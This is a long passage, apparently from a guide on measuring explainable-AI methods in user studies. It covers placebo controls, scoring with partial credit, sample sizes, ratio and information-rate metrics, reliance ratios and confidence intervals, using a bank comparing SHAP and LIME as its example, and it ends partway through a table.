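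If the bank compares SHAP only with LIME and LIME scores 72%, SHAP wins, but the bank still doesn't know whether either method is worth using. Orgad and colleagues object to comparing explanation methods only with one another. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a guide to designing such experiments, says that a condition without explanations is especially important when it is unclear whether explanations have any influence.

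Simulation tasks need a slightly different control condition, because showing people the model's output for the case they are predicting would give away the answer. The control group can instead study earlier cases with the model's outputs but no explanations, and then predict the outputs for new cases.

The control group should also have any information that the explanation repeats. The written explanations in the study by Lukassen and colleagues described SHAP values and accuracy figures. A judge with the text would therefore have known more than a judge with only the forecast, even if the prose was useless. So the researchers compared judges with and without the text, all of whom had the values and figures. The judges' accuracy was 39.2% with the text and 41.7% without it, which is not a significant difference.

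### Placebo explanations

Empty explanations, such as the placebic ones in the Social Security study, go back to an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues. A researcher asked 120 people at a library copying machine to let her or him go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a request with no explanation, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the explanation was "because I have to make copies", which gives no reason.

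Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried this with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people to plan meals with a nutrition app for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was. The researchers had scripted the recommendations, so there was no algorithm.

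On a five-point scale, median agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 without explanations, 4 with placebo explanations and 5 with real ones. Eight of the ten people in the placebo group agreed that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data. Nobody without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

Eiband and colleagues did not test these results for significance because the groups were so small. If the placebo had no effect, a split of none against four in two groups of ten would still occur about 9% of the time. The placebo also gave people a weak reason to follow the recommendation, since it told them that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation". The study is therefore better evidence that experimenters need a placebo condition than of the size of the placebo effect. Eiband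 and colleagues recommend using such a condition as a baseline, because without one a researcher may attribute an effect to an explanation's content when any explanation would have had the same effect.

In the Social Security study by Shymanski and colleagues, the average error on the final test was 2.87 years without explanations, 3.05 with placebos and 2.52 with real explanations. A study can miss a difference between two groups because it is too small, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test to check whether any difference between the placebo and no-explanation groups was smaller than half a year. By that standard, the two groups were equivalent (p = 0.036).

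These figures are also a reason to keep both the placebo and no-explanation controls. Real explanations beat placebos by 0.53 years but beat no explanation by only 0.35, so a comparison with placebos alone would have overstated their benefit.

Lukassen and colleagues also included a placebo, and found that the language models' confidence rose because text was present, whatever it contained. People may respond differently. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that participants significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when it gave weak explanations that made little sense to humans.

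The choice of placebo matters because if a random heat map makes people distrust a good model, beating it proves very little. Shymanski and colleagues consider random or false explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline for people, though random ones are useful for testing computed scores. For the bank, a reasonable placebo would match the SHAP list in layout and length but only repeat entries from the application, with a note that the model took them into account.

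### Questions that are too easy or too hard

Even with good controls, a test can fail to show a difference between explanations if its questions are too easy or too hard. When almost everyone answers correctly (a ceiling effect) or almost nobody does (a floor effect), all the groups get nearly the same score, even if some had useful explanations and others didn't.

In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) asked 86 people to predict the moves of a program playing an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe, with 36 squares and four in a row to win. One group saw no explanations, and seven others saw different combinations of three charts showing how the program rated the squares. Each person watched three games and then predicted four moves. The first three moves were hard to predict and the fourth was easy. Ten people got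 the first right, three the second, three the third and 80 the fourth. When the researchers scored answers as right or wrong, they found no significant differences between the groups.

Right-or-wrong scoring gets worse as the number of possible outputs grows, because there is still only one right answer. It also gives every mistake the same zero, whether someone picks the program's second-ranked square or one it ranks near the bottom.

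Koujalgi and colleagues give partial credit using the program's own ratings. For every square, the program estimates its chance of winning minus its chance of losing if it plays there. Loss in value is the rating of the square the program chose minus the rating of the square the person predicted:

loss in value = V(program's move) − V(predicted move)

On the first move, the program rated its best square 0.2118 and its second-best 0.2009, so someone who predicted the second-best lost 0.0109. On the second move, the top two ratings were 0.2438 and 0.2011, so someone who made the same mistake lost 0.0427, about four times as much. The difference seems fair, since the top two squares were nearly tied on the first move.

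Loss in rank counts how many places down the program's list the predicted square is, so both of these mistakes score 1. It suits models whose ratings have no obvious meaning, but it ignores how far apart the ratings are. The researchers also grouped ranks into school grades, giving an A to any of the program's top four squares.

Another measure, modified rank-biased overlap, scores a whole group. It ranks the squares by how often the group predicted them and compares that ranking with the program's on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The standard formula was modified because it gave 0.57 to a group in which everybody had predicted the fourth move correctly, and 0.65 to a group in which some people had not. With the modified formula, the two groups scored 1 and 0.955.

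Partial credit helped only a little. The only significant result using loss in rank was that, on the first move, the group with one particular pair of charts predicted worse squares than the others (p = 0.042). If the researchers tested each of the four moves separately, they had nearly a one-in-five chance of getting at least one such result by luck. They also reanalysed an earlier study of 124 people and a game with four possible moves, and found nothing significant. They acknowledge that some floor and ceiling effects are real. No scoring rule will separate participants when 80 of 86 see the winning move.

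In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues had more success in a study with 69 people, two versions of the explanations and 17 predictions. The versions differed visibly on one prediction when answers were scored right or wrong, and on six when they were scored by loss in value. The researchers judged this from plots, which is weaker evidence than a planned test, but the differences led them to a real fault in one version, which listed the program's top five options for its previous move. The list was a good guide to the next move on three of the six predictions, but it misled people on the other three, where the game had just changed course.

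The bank can use loss in value only if officers predict something that can be partly right. A prediction of "approve" or "refuse" is either right or wrong, but the model also produces a probability, which officers could estimate instead. An officer who estimates 40% when the model's probability is 46% is off by 6 points. The bank should also test the questions on a few people first and replace any that nearly everyone gets right or wrong.

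### One method per person or all of them

In a between-subjects design, each person uses one method, while in a within-subjects design, each person uses all of them. A within-subjects design keeps differences between people from obscuring the difference between methods, because the same officer, with the same speed and experience, uses both SHAP and LIME. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of AI systems that look up documents before answering, used a two-stage within-subjects design to measure directly how explanations changed each person's judgement.

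People can improve at a task through practice alone. In the study by Shymanski and colleagues, average error fell between practice and test by about 11% in the group without explanations and by about 15% in the group with real explanations. If the study had included only the second group, the explanations would have seemed responsible for an improvement that came mostly from practice.

The same doubt applies to *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), which compares people's trust in a baseline phase with their trust in a second phase with explanations. Trust rose significantly for all three formats tested, for example from 56.4 to 59.9 points for explanations written as rules, but this may be because people had used the system for longer by the second phase.

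The standard remedy is counterbalancing, in which half the officers start with SHAP and the other half with LIME. The bank should also rotate the applications, so that neither method always gets the easy ones. Counterbalancing spreads the effect of practice evenly, but officers still carry over what they learned from the first method. An officer who discovers from SHAP lists that missed payments count heavily will still know it when she moves on to LIME, so her results with LIME will partly reflect what she learned from SHAP. If officers learn less from LIME than from SHAP, the carry-over effects in the two orders won't cancel out. Koujalgi and colleagues, whose participants also did two other tasks, randomised the order and still named learning as a threat to their results.

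Within-subjects designs work better for measuring quick reactions, such as how long an officer takes to find the largest contribution in a list. For measures that depend on what people have learned about the model, it is safer to give each person one method and recruit more people.

### How many answers are enough

Suppose the bank expects officers to answer 70% of questions correctly without SHAP lists and hopes for 80% with them. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists (the power of the test), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The usual approximation for the number of answers in each group is

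n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term reflects how much right-or-wrong answers vary by chance. Because the difference is squared, detecting a small improvement takes many answers. Telling 75% from 80% takes about 1,090 per group. With eleven people per group giving one answer each, roughly the group size that Koujalgi and colleagues had, a study can reliably detect only a difference about as large as that between 25% and 75%.

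The figure of 290 assumes independent answers, but answers from the same officer are likely to be correlated. If she has misunderstood the lists, she will probably get several questions wrong. The bank can correct for this by multiplying 290 by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. With ten answers each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the bank needs about 550 answers per group. That takes 55 officers, compared with 29 if the answers were independent.

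Extra control groups raise the number of answers needed again. If the bank compares SHAP with three other conditions, it has three chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate among the three comparisons raises the requirement from 290 independent answers per group to nearly 390.

### Designs that other laboratories can reuse

A study can meet all these conditions for fairness and still not be comparable with other studies. In spring 2025, researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, to work on that problem. According to the seminar report, *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), one speaker had found nearly 250 properties proposed for evaluating explanations across 160 publications, and another noted that researchers have tried to replicate few studies.

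The seminar participants proposed a shared list of criteria, such as actual understanding, perceived understanding and reliance. Each criterion has a definition and a note on whether the evidence comes from the model or from people, and whether that evidence is objective or subjective. They also outlined complete experiments that others could adapt.

In the most detailed comparison, nurses decide which of ten patients gets the only free bed in an intensive care unit. They first decide alone and then see an AI system's ranking of the patients by urgency. One group sees only the ranking, another sees it with counterfactual explanations, and another sees it with feature attributions. The AI is right in 80% of the cases, and the researchers report results separately for the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. They also record the chosen patient's position in the correct ranking,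 which gives partial credit much as loss in rank does.

This design includes most of the controls above, because each nurse's first decision shows what she would do without the AI. But deciding first may change how she then responds to the AI. In the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw a model's weights were worse at correcting its odd predictions, except in the experiment where they had written down their own estimates first. This design could therefore miss a problem that occurs in hospitals where nurses see the ranking straight away. It also has no placebo group, which would be easy to add.

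The seminar report recommends calculating the sample size in advance but doesn't do so for its examples. The calculation matters even more when the results are split by whether the AI was right. If the AI is wrong in one case out of five, a study needs about 1,450 independent answers per group to collect 290 on the cases where it is wrong.

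## Turning results into a ratio or a rate

Suppose the bank has run its comparison with one group of officers who saw no explanations and two groups who each used a different explanation method. It knows how many questions each group answered correctly and how long they took. It still has to turn those figures into a metric it can base its choice on, and *Lean Analytics* recommends a ratio or a rate.

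### The case for ratios and the case against

Croll and Yoskovitz illustrate their reasons in chapter 2 of the book with a car journey. Ratios are easier to act on, because a driver who knows her speed, not just the distance covered, can tell whether she must go faster to arrive on time. Ratios are comparative, because dividing current speed by the average for the past hour shows whether the car is speeding up. They also suit quantities in tension, such as distance covered and traffic tickets, since driving faster increases both.

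A ratio contains the comparison the bank needs only if the baseline is in the denominator. A score of 80% correct, for example, is a ratio of right answers to all answers, but it has no baseline.

Ratios also cancel units. If explanations lengthen a decision from 10 seconds to 12 at the bank and from 10 minutes to 12 at a hospital, the ratio is 1.2 in both cases. This makes the results easy to compare, but the hospital loses two minutes per patient and the bank two seconds per applicant, a difference that matters to anyone paying for the time.

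A ratio is most useful when it combines opposed quantities, but it is also riskiest then, because the formula fixes how much of one quantity offsets a given amount of the other. Distance per ticket gives the same score to a driver with one ticket in 100 miles and a driver with ten in 1,000, although the second may be about to lose her licence. Choosing the formula is therefore a value judgement, much as Hoffman and colleagues say choosing a threshold is.

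*Ratio metrics* (2014), a blog post about A/B tests at Spotify, advises against using a ratio of two quantities without a very good reason, because both quantities can change. If a product change increases listening sessions by 10% and listening time by 5%, people are listening more, but the average session is about 4.5% shorter. The post recommends totals, or a denominator that the change cannot affect, such as the number of registered users in each group.

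The same thing can happen in a study of explanations. Suppose officers may skip questions, and without explanations they answer all 100 and get 70 right. With explanations they skip the 20 hardest and get 64 right, which is 80% of the questions they answered but only 64% of those they were asked. Dividing by questions asked solves this, and an experimenter, unlike Spotify, can fix that number in advance. The objection is therefore weaker in an experiment, but it still applies wherever participants influence the denominator, for instance by choosing how long to take. *How to Make Things Faster* (Millsap, 2023) draws a milder conclusion that seems about right. It recommends looking at both the numerator and the denominator to find out why a ratio improved.

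### Three ways to score the same results

In this invented set of results for the bank, officers predict whether the model will approve or refuse each applicant. The model approves half of the applicants in the test, and officers mistake approvals for refusals as often as they mistake refusals for approvals.

| Group | Correct | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 10 seconds |
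| Method A | 80% | 12 seconds |
| Method B | 75% | 7 seconds |

The simplest form divides one accuracy by the other:

accuracy ratio = accuracy with explanations ÷ accuracy without

This gives 0.80 ÷ 0.70 = 1.14 for method A and 0.75 ÷ 0.70 = 1.07 for method B. Another form measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

gap closed = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

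Method A closes 0.10 ÷ 0.30 = 33% of the gap and method B closes 0.05 ÷ 0.30 = 17%. The gap closed is also the share of errors that the explanations removed, since method A cut the errors from 30 in a hundred to 20. (Fraction of loss explained, a score that researchers compute without human participants, has the same form.)

Both formulas put A ahead. They can rank two methods differently only when the baselines differ, because with a shared baseline each formula depends only on accuracy with explanations.

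The gap closed is measured against a ceiling of 100%, which people may not be able to reach. If the officers see only part of each application, perhaps nobody could get more than 90% right, in which case method A has closed half of the achievable gap. For decisions made with AI advice, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a more realistic ceiling, which is the performance achieved by optimally combining the information in the person's own prediction and the AI's recommendation.

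Unlike the previous two formulas, the information transfer rate uses response times. *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* defines it as the mutual information between people's answers and the model's outputs, divided by the average response time. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured here in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

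Since the model approves half of the applicants, there is one bit of uncertainty about each output before an officer answers. Suppose an officer who is right 80% of the time answers "refuse". There is now an 80% chance that the model refuses and a 20% chance that it approves. The uncertainty left over is the binary entropy of her accuracy *p*:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

For 80% this is 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.722 bits. Her answer has removed the rest, so it carries 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. Dividing by the time gives the rate:

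information transfer rate = (1 − H(p)) ÷ average response time

| Group | Accuracy ratio | Gap closed | Bits per answer | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1 | 0% | 0.119 | 0.012 |
| Method A | 1.14 | 33% | 0.278 | 0.023 |
| Method B | 1.07 | 17% | 0.189 | 0.027 |

By this measure B leads. Method A would have to take less than about 10.3 seconds per answer to overtake it.

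Counting correct answers per second would be simpler but would reward guessing. Someone who tosses a coin once a second averages half a correct answer per second, seven times as many as the officers without explanations, yet those answers convey no information. Schmidt and Biessmann combine speed and accuracy because they assume that faster and more accurate decisions indicate intuitive understanding. This is plausible for sorting text or images at a glance, but less so for a refused applicant working out what to do next year, who may understand more because she took longer.

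The shortcut 1 − H(p) works only for balanced outputs and symmetric errors. It would credit 0.278 bits to the officer who scores 80% by always answering "refuse" when the model refuses four applicants in five, although her answers carry no information. For cases like this the bank needs the general formula, which sums over every combination of an officer's answer *h* and a model output *m*:

I = Σ p(h, m) log₂ [p(h, m) ÷ (p(h) p(m))]

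Even a correctly calculated rate can favour officers a bank would not want. An officer who is right 60% of the time after one second transfers 0.029 bits per second, a higher rate than either method achieves. Because mutual information measures only how predictable one thing is from another, an officer who is wrong 80% of the time scores the same as one who is right 80% of the time.

The choice between methods A and B depends on what the bank most needs. Suppose that on 300 cases, officers make 60 errors in 60 minutes with method A, 75 errors in 35 minutes with method B, and 90 errors in 50 minutes with no explanation. If each error leads to a complaint, the gap closed is the right score because it is the share of complaints avoided. If too few staff are doing a quick first screening, and somebody checks the doubtful cases later, the information rate is more relevant. The accuracy ratio suits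 a benefit that grows with the number of right answers, such as a fee for each one. A bank that doesn't know which case applies would do better to compare the errors and minutes directly than to use any of the three scores.

Schmidt and Biessmann also measure trust by dividing one information rate by another. The first is the rate between people's answers and the model's outputs, and the second is the rate between people's answers and the truth, so a value above one indicates a bias towards the model. They want this coefficient to reflect response time as well as the answers, but if both rates come from the same answers, both are divided by the same response time, which cancels. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) raises a different objection, that the coefficient measures agreement rather than reliance. It suggests asking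 participants to choose, case by case, whether to rely on the model or on themselves.

### Ratios for relying on advice

An officer who sees the model's decision before making her own needs a different kind of score. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses two ratios. Each person decides alone, sees the advice, and then decides again.

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice correct

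relative self-reliance = correct answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where the first answer was correct and the advice wrong

Suppose officers judge 100 old applications for which the bank knows the right decision:

| First answer | Model's advice | Applications | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 |

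Relative AI reliance is 12 ÷ 24 = 50%, and relative self-reliance is 10 ÷ 14 = 71%. Both leave out the 62 applications on which the officer and the model agreed from the start. Counting every case of correct advice would raise the first figure to 68 ÷ 80 = 85%, but in 56 of those 68 cases the officer already had the right answer and the advice only confirmed it.

Some studies include these cases. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. They also found ten that used what they call the traditional view. That view would count the last row of the table as six cases of over-reliance, although the officers would have been wrong without the model too. Two studies can therefore report different rates of over-reliance for identical behaviour.

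The two ratios have to be read together, because somebody who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance, so either ratio alone would have been misleading.

On a yes-or-no task, we can check whether people tell good advice from bad by adding two percentages from the cases where they disagree with the advice: how often they switch when the advice is right, and how often they keep their own answer when it is wrong. An officer who switches in 30% of disagreements, regardless of the case, will score about 30% on the first and 70% on the second. Blind switching at any rate gives a total of about 100%, so only a higher total is evidence that people can tell the difference.

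Schemmer and colleagues tried the ratios on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw the AI's verdict, and the other also saw the words that LIME had picked out as important. With LIME, relative AI reliance rose from 29.59% to 38.87% (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance did not change significantly (71.87% to 69.45%). Without explanations, people gave up their own answer almost as often for wrong advice (28.1%) as for correct advice (29.6%). This suggests that they could barely tell the two apart, although the paper takes their high self-reliance as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. The two ratios add up to 101.5% for that group and 108.3% for the LIME group, compared with 100% for blind switching. Consistent with this, accuracy fell by 1.56 points after people saw the bare advice and rose by 2.45 points after they saw advice with explanations,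 a significant difference (p = 0.02).

The ratios can also help to show whether officers and model do better together than either would alone. Let CA be the number of cases in which only the advice was correct (24 in the table) and IA the number in which only the officer's first answer was (14). If nothing changes where the two agree, the pair beats the model when

relative self-reliance × IA > (1 − relative AI reliance) × CA

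In the table this would require 10 > 12, so the officers, who end up with 78 right decisions, do worse than the model with 80. Schemmer and colleagues give this inequality as the condition for beating both human and AI, but it covers only the AI. To beat the officers' own 70, the pair must also satisfy

relative AI reliance × CA > (1 − relative self-reliance) × IA

which it does, because 12 > 4. The second inequality matters for their own experiment. They had chosen the reviews so that the AI was right on only half of them, and people given the bare advice ended up more accurate than the AI but slightly less accurate than they had been alone.

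Schemmer and colleagues think relative AI reliance may have been so low because deciding first made people reluctant to switch. They suggest instead training a model on decisions people made without advice and using it to estimate what each person would have decided first. The bank could then show officers the advice straight away, but its ratios would depend on how accurate those estimates were.

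### How ratios mislead

An accuracy ratio does not show the starting accuracy. Improving from 50% to 60% gives a ratio of 1.2 and removes 20% of the errors, while improving from 90% to 99% gives a ratio of only 1.1 but removes 90% of the errors. A reader who cares about errors but sees only the two ratios will pick the wrong method.

The natural zero of a yes-or-no task is 50% correct, the score expected from guessing, rather than 0%. Method A raised accuracy from 20 points above chance to 30, a ratio of 1.5 instead of 1.14. In bits per answer, the ratio is 2.3. All of these ratios correctly describe the same officers, so someone who wants to make method A look impressive can choose the largest. This is a reason to fix the formula before collecting the data.

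A small denominator is a more serious problem. Suppose people without explanations are right 52% of the time, and explanations raise this to 70% with no change in speed. The information rate then goes up about 103-fold. If the baseline had been 55%, the rate would have gone up about 16-fold. A baseline difference of three correct answers in a hundred, which could easily be luck, therefore changes the result by a factor of about six.

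The same thing can happen to measures of reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that researchers have reported the two sides of reliance separately, added them, divided one by the other, or treated them as a pair. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses an "appropriate reliance ratio", which divides the rate at which people accept correct advice by the rate at which they accept wrong advice. If officers accept correct advice 40% of the time and wrong advice 5% of the time, the ratio is 8. If they accept wrong advice 2% of the time instead, the ratio is 20. The ratio therefore becomes less stable as people get better at resisting wrong advice, and it is undefined when nobody accepts any. Reporting the two rates separately avoids this problem.

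Averaging individual ratios can also mislead. Suppose one officer goes from 50% to 90% correct with explanations and another goes from 90% to 50%. Their ratios are 1.8 and 0.56, which average 1.18, an apparent gain of 18%. But their average accuracy is 70% both with and without explanations, so the ratio of the averages is 1. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide for psychologists and neuroscientists, calls averaging the individual ratios the "index method". In his simulations it gave biased and highly variable results, because a few people with denominators near zero dominated the average. Larger samples could make its confidence intervals *less* reliable, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. The method is defensible when no individual denominator comes near zero and the numerator varies more for people with larger denominators, but Franz found that researchers typically do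 not report checking these conditions.

Schemmer and colleagues' ratios have the same problem if researchers calculate them separately for each person. Each participant judged 16 reviews, half of them with wrong advice, and people's first answers were right a little over half the time. This leaves about four cases in each person's denominator, so one decision changes that person's ratio by about 25 percentage points. It is safer to add up the cases for the whole group and divide once.

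Information rates also need pooling because, in a small sample, random answers will match the model's outputs slightly better or worse than chance, and either deviation raises the calculated rate. With 20 answers from one officer, guessing on a balanced task will appear to carry about 0.04 bits per answer, a third of the actual rate for officers without explanations.

### Intervals and raw values

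The uncertainty in both parts of a ratio carries over to the ratio. With 290 independent answers in each group, the number from the earlier sample-size calculation, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of 1.04 to 1.26 for method A's accuracy ratio. The interval for its gap closed, reported as 33%, is 11% to 50%. For method B, that interval is −9% to 36%, so B may have made the officers slightly less accurate.

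These formulas assume independent answers, and there is no equally simple one for an information rate. Resampling, also called the bootstrap, handles both problems:

1. From each group, draw as many officers as it contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Take all the answers and times of every officer drawn.
2. Pool the answers and calculate the ratio once for the whole draw.
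3. Repeat this a few thousand times. Franz used 2,000 repetitions.
4. Sort the results and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is an approximate 95% interval.

The bank must draw officers rather than single answers, because each officer's answers are correlated and drawing them separately would make the interval too narrow. If each officer worked both with and without explanations, the bank must keep her two sets of results together in the draw. To compare A with B, the bank should calculate the difference between their scores in every repetition, because checking whether two separate intervals overlap can miss a real difference.

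Franz considers the ordinary bootstrap safe when there are at least 15 people and the denominator is clearly different from zero, with a standard error less than a third of its value. An accuracy of 70% will easily meet the condition on the denominator, but an information rate from people who are nearly guessing may not.

For harder cases Franz recommends Fieller's method, which tests every possible value of the ratio. If the true ratio is 2, then the numerator minus twice the denominator should differ from zero only by chance. The confidence interval consists of all the values that pass this test. When the denominator could be zero, the interval has no upper or lower limit. This correctly reflects how little the data show, though it can look like a malfunction. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) also points out that any method that always produces finite limits can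 miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. In one published data set that Franz reanalysed, Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, and every other method he tried gave one below 10.

A ratio must appear beside the raw values even when it has an interval, because the interval doesn't show the base. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode the AI's wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. The paper also reports an odds ratio of 0.91, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.20. A manager who saw only the odds ratio might conclude that explanations made people 9% less likely to correct the AI. The percentages show a drop of 2.3 points, or about 6%, and the interval includes 1, so there may have been no drop at all.

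The bank should report each group's accuracy and average time, the number of officers and answers in each group, and the score expected from guessing. If it measures reliance, it should include the full table of first answers, advice and final answers. A regulator who cares more about errors than time can then calculate the gap closed, even if the report leads with the information rate. The regulator couldn't calculate it from a report that said only that method B is 2.3 times as good as no explanation.

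## Experiments that compared methods by a rate or a ratio

Two experiments used a rate or a ratio to rank real explanation methods. In 2019, Schmidt and Biessmann's *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* used the information transfer rate to compare LIME with a simpler method. In 2022, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, by Colin, Fel and colleagues, compared six kinds of saliency map by a ratio of accuracies. The models explained in both experiments sorted texts or pictures into a few categories. Experiments from 2026 address similar questions about language models that explain themselves in words.

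### Bits per second for books and film reviews

Schmidt and Biessmann start from three propositions: the task and the model should be fixed, a quality measure should capture intuitive understanding, and fast, accurate decisions indicate that understanding. Their argument depends mostly on the third, because it lets researchers use speed and accuracy, which a website can log, to measure intuitive understanding, which nobody can observe.

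They set two tasks. In one, people read a book's description and chose among nine categories. In the other, they read one of 1,024 IMDb film reviews and decided whether it was positive or negative. The model for both tasks was a logistic regression, which gives every word a weight for each category and adds up the weights of the words in the text. It was right on about 86% of the books and 87% of the reviews.

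Each explanation was three words highlighted in yellow. LIME chose them by making 2,500 copies of the text with random words missing and estimating which words mattered most to the model's output. The other method, COVAR, measured how strongly each word's presence was associated with the model's predictions across the whole test set. It then highlighted the words in the text most strongly associated with the model's predicted category.

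Nine workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, labelled each text. Each worker saw the text with no highlights, with LIME's highlights or with COVAR's, chosen at random. Their task was to give the correct category. They did not see the model's prediction or know that a model was involved, so the rate measures how well they agreed with a model they were not trying to predict. The paper does not give the total number of workers.

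| | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books: correct answers | 61.7% | 64.5% | 65.9% |
| Books: seconds per answer | 8.67 | 8.10 | 8.12 |
| Books: bits per second about the model | 0.156 | 0.179 | 0.189 |
| Reviews: correct answers | 78.0% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| Reviews: seconds per answer | 8.91 | 7.18 | 6.66 |
| Reviews: bits per second about the model | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.072 |

COVAR came first on both tasks, raising the information transfer rate by 21% for books and 260% for reviews, compared with 15% and 125% for LIME. COVAR was also about 53 times faster to compute. The 260% increase came mostly from workers' closer agreement with the model. Each answer carried about 2.7 times as many bits about the model's output, and workers took 25% less time to give it.

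The improvements in accuracy and time were statistically significant (p < 0.01). However, the tests assume independent answers, and one worker could presumably label many texts. The rates are also reported without confidence intervals. In one of the nine book categories, workers with LIME's highlights were right slightly less often than workers without any highlights (83.8% against 85.3%).

### Understanding or copying

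Suppose the three yellow words in a review are "hilarious", "warmth" and "unforgettable". A worker can click "positive" without reading the rest. She will be fast and agree with the model, so she will score well on the information transfer rate, but she may not know how the model would treat a review that praises the actors and condemns the plot. COVAR is especially prone to this problem because it picks words associated with the model's predicted category.

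Workers without highlights were right on 78% of the reviews, and those with COVAR on 84.5%. The rise could reflect better reading, more copying of the model or some of each, because the model was right on 87% and copying it would also have made workers more accurate.

The trust coefficient, which is the information rate about the model divided by the rate about the truth, gives a better indication.

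| | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.946 | 0.956 | 0.959 |
| Reviews | 0.713 | 0.961 | 1.215 |

On reviews, workers with COVAR's highlights gave answers that were more informative about the model than about the films. If their errors were roughly symmetric, the rates imply that their agreement with the model rose by 14 points, from about 74% to about 88%, while their accuracy rose by only 6.5 points. The information transfer rate therefore probably counted some copying as interpretability, and the method that scored best for interpretability also biased workers most strongly towards the model.

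Schmidt and Biessmann treat a coefficient of one as the boundary, and conclude that workers with LIME's highlights did not tend to repeat the model's mistakes. But workers who had no contact with the model scored 0.946 on books and 0.713 on reviews, so the coefficient to expect without the model's influence depends on the task. If a model is right 87% of the time on a balanced yes-or-no task, a person who copied every output would score about 2.3, and one who always gave the true answer would score about 0.44. It makes more sense to compare each coefficient with the one for workers without highlights. By that comparison, LIME moved workers' answers much closer to the model's on reviews, and neither method moved them much on books.

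The researchers ran a separate test with random highlights on the books, which lowered the information transfer rate by 4.5% compared with no highlights. This suggests that highlighting alone does not help. However, the trust coefficient in that test was only 0.673. If the 4.5% is relative to the main experiment, workers with random highlights would have given more information per second about the true categories (0.221 bits) than workers with LIME or COVAR did. The two experiments probably differed in some other way, so the random-highlight test is a weak control.

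### Testing people once the explanations are gone

Colin and colleagues took the explanations away before the test, which is one way to separate understanding from copying. Participants first studied pictures with the model's outputs and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the model's outputs for new pictures without maps, so a map that only revealed the output would not have helped them.

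Their measure, Utility-K, is accuracy with explanations divided by accuracy without them, after participants have studied *K* training examples. Accuracy means agreement with the model, whether or not the model was right. Each of the three rounds had five training pictures and seven test pictures, and participants could look back at the training pictures during the test. Colin and colleagues define the overall utility as the area under the curve of these ratios. Their published scores match the plain average of the three ratios. For example, the ratios for Grad-CAM in the first scenario below are 77.6 ÷ 55.7 = 1.39, 85.7 ÷ 66.2 = 1.29 and 84.1 ÷ 62.9 = 1.34, and the utility is 1.34.

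The researchers recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed 723 of them after screening, about 30 in each of eight groups in each scenario. Nobody was in more than one group. One group saw no maps, and a control group saw maps of whatever stood out to the eye in the picture, regardless of the model. The other six groups each used one of these methods:

- Saliency marks the pixels where a small change would alter the output most.
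- Gradient-Input multiplies that sensitivity by the pixel's value.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the sensitivities as the picture fades in from a blank one.
- SmoothGrad averages the map over many noisy copies of the picture.
- Occlusion covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how the output changes.
- Grad-CAM works from a late stage of the network and gives a coarser map.

In the first scenario, a model used the background, such as snow or grass, to distinguish huskies from wolves, and participants had to discover this bias. The model misclassified half of the pictures, so anyone who only recognised the animals would have scored about 50%. The second scenario used leaves from two plant families that a layperson cannot tell apart by shape. The third used two kinds of fox from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The model often confused the two, and the aim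 was to understand its failures.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
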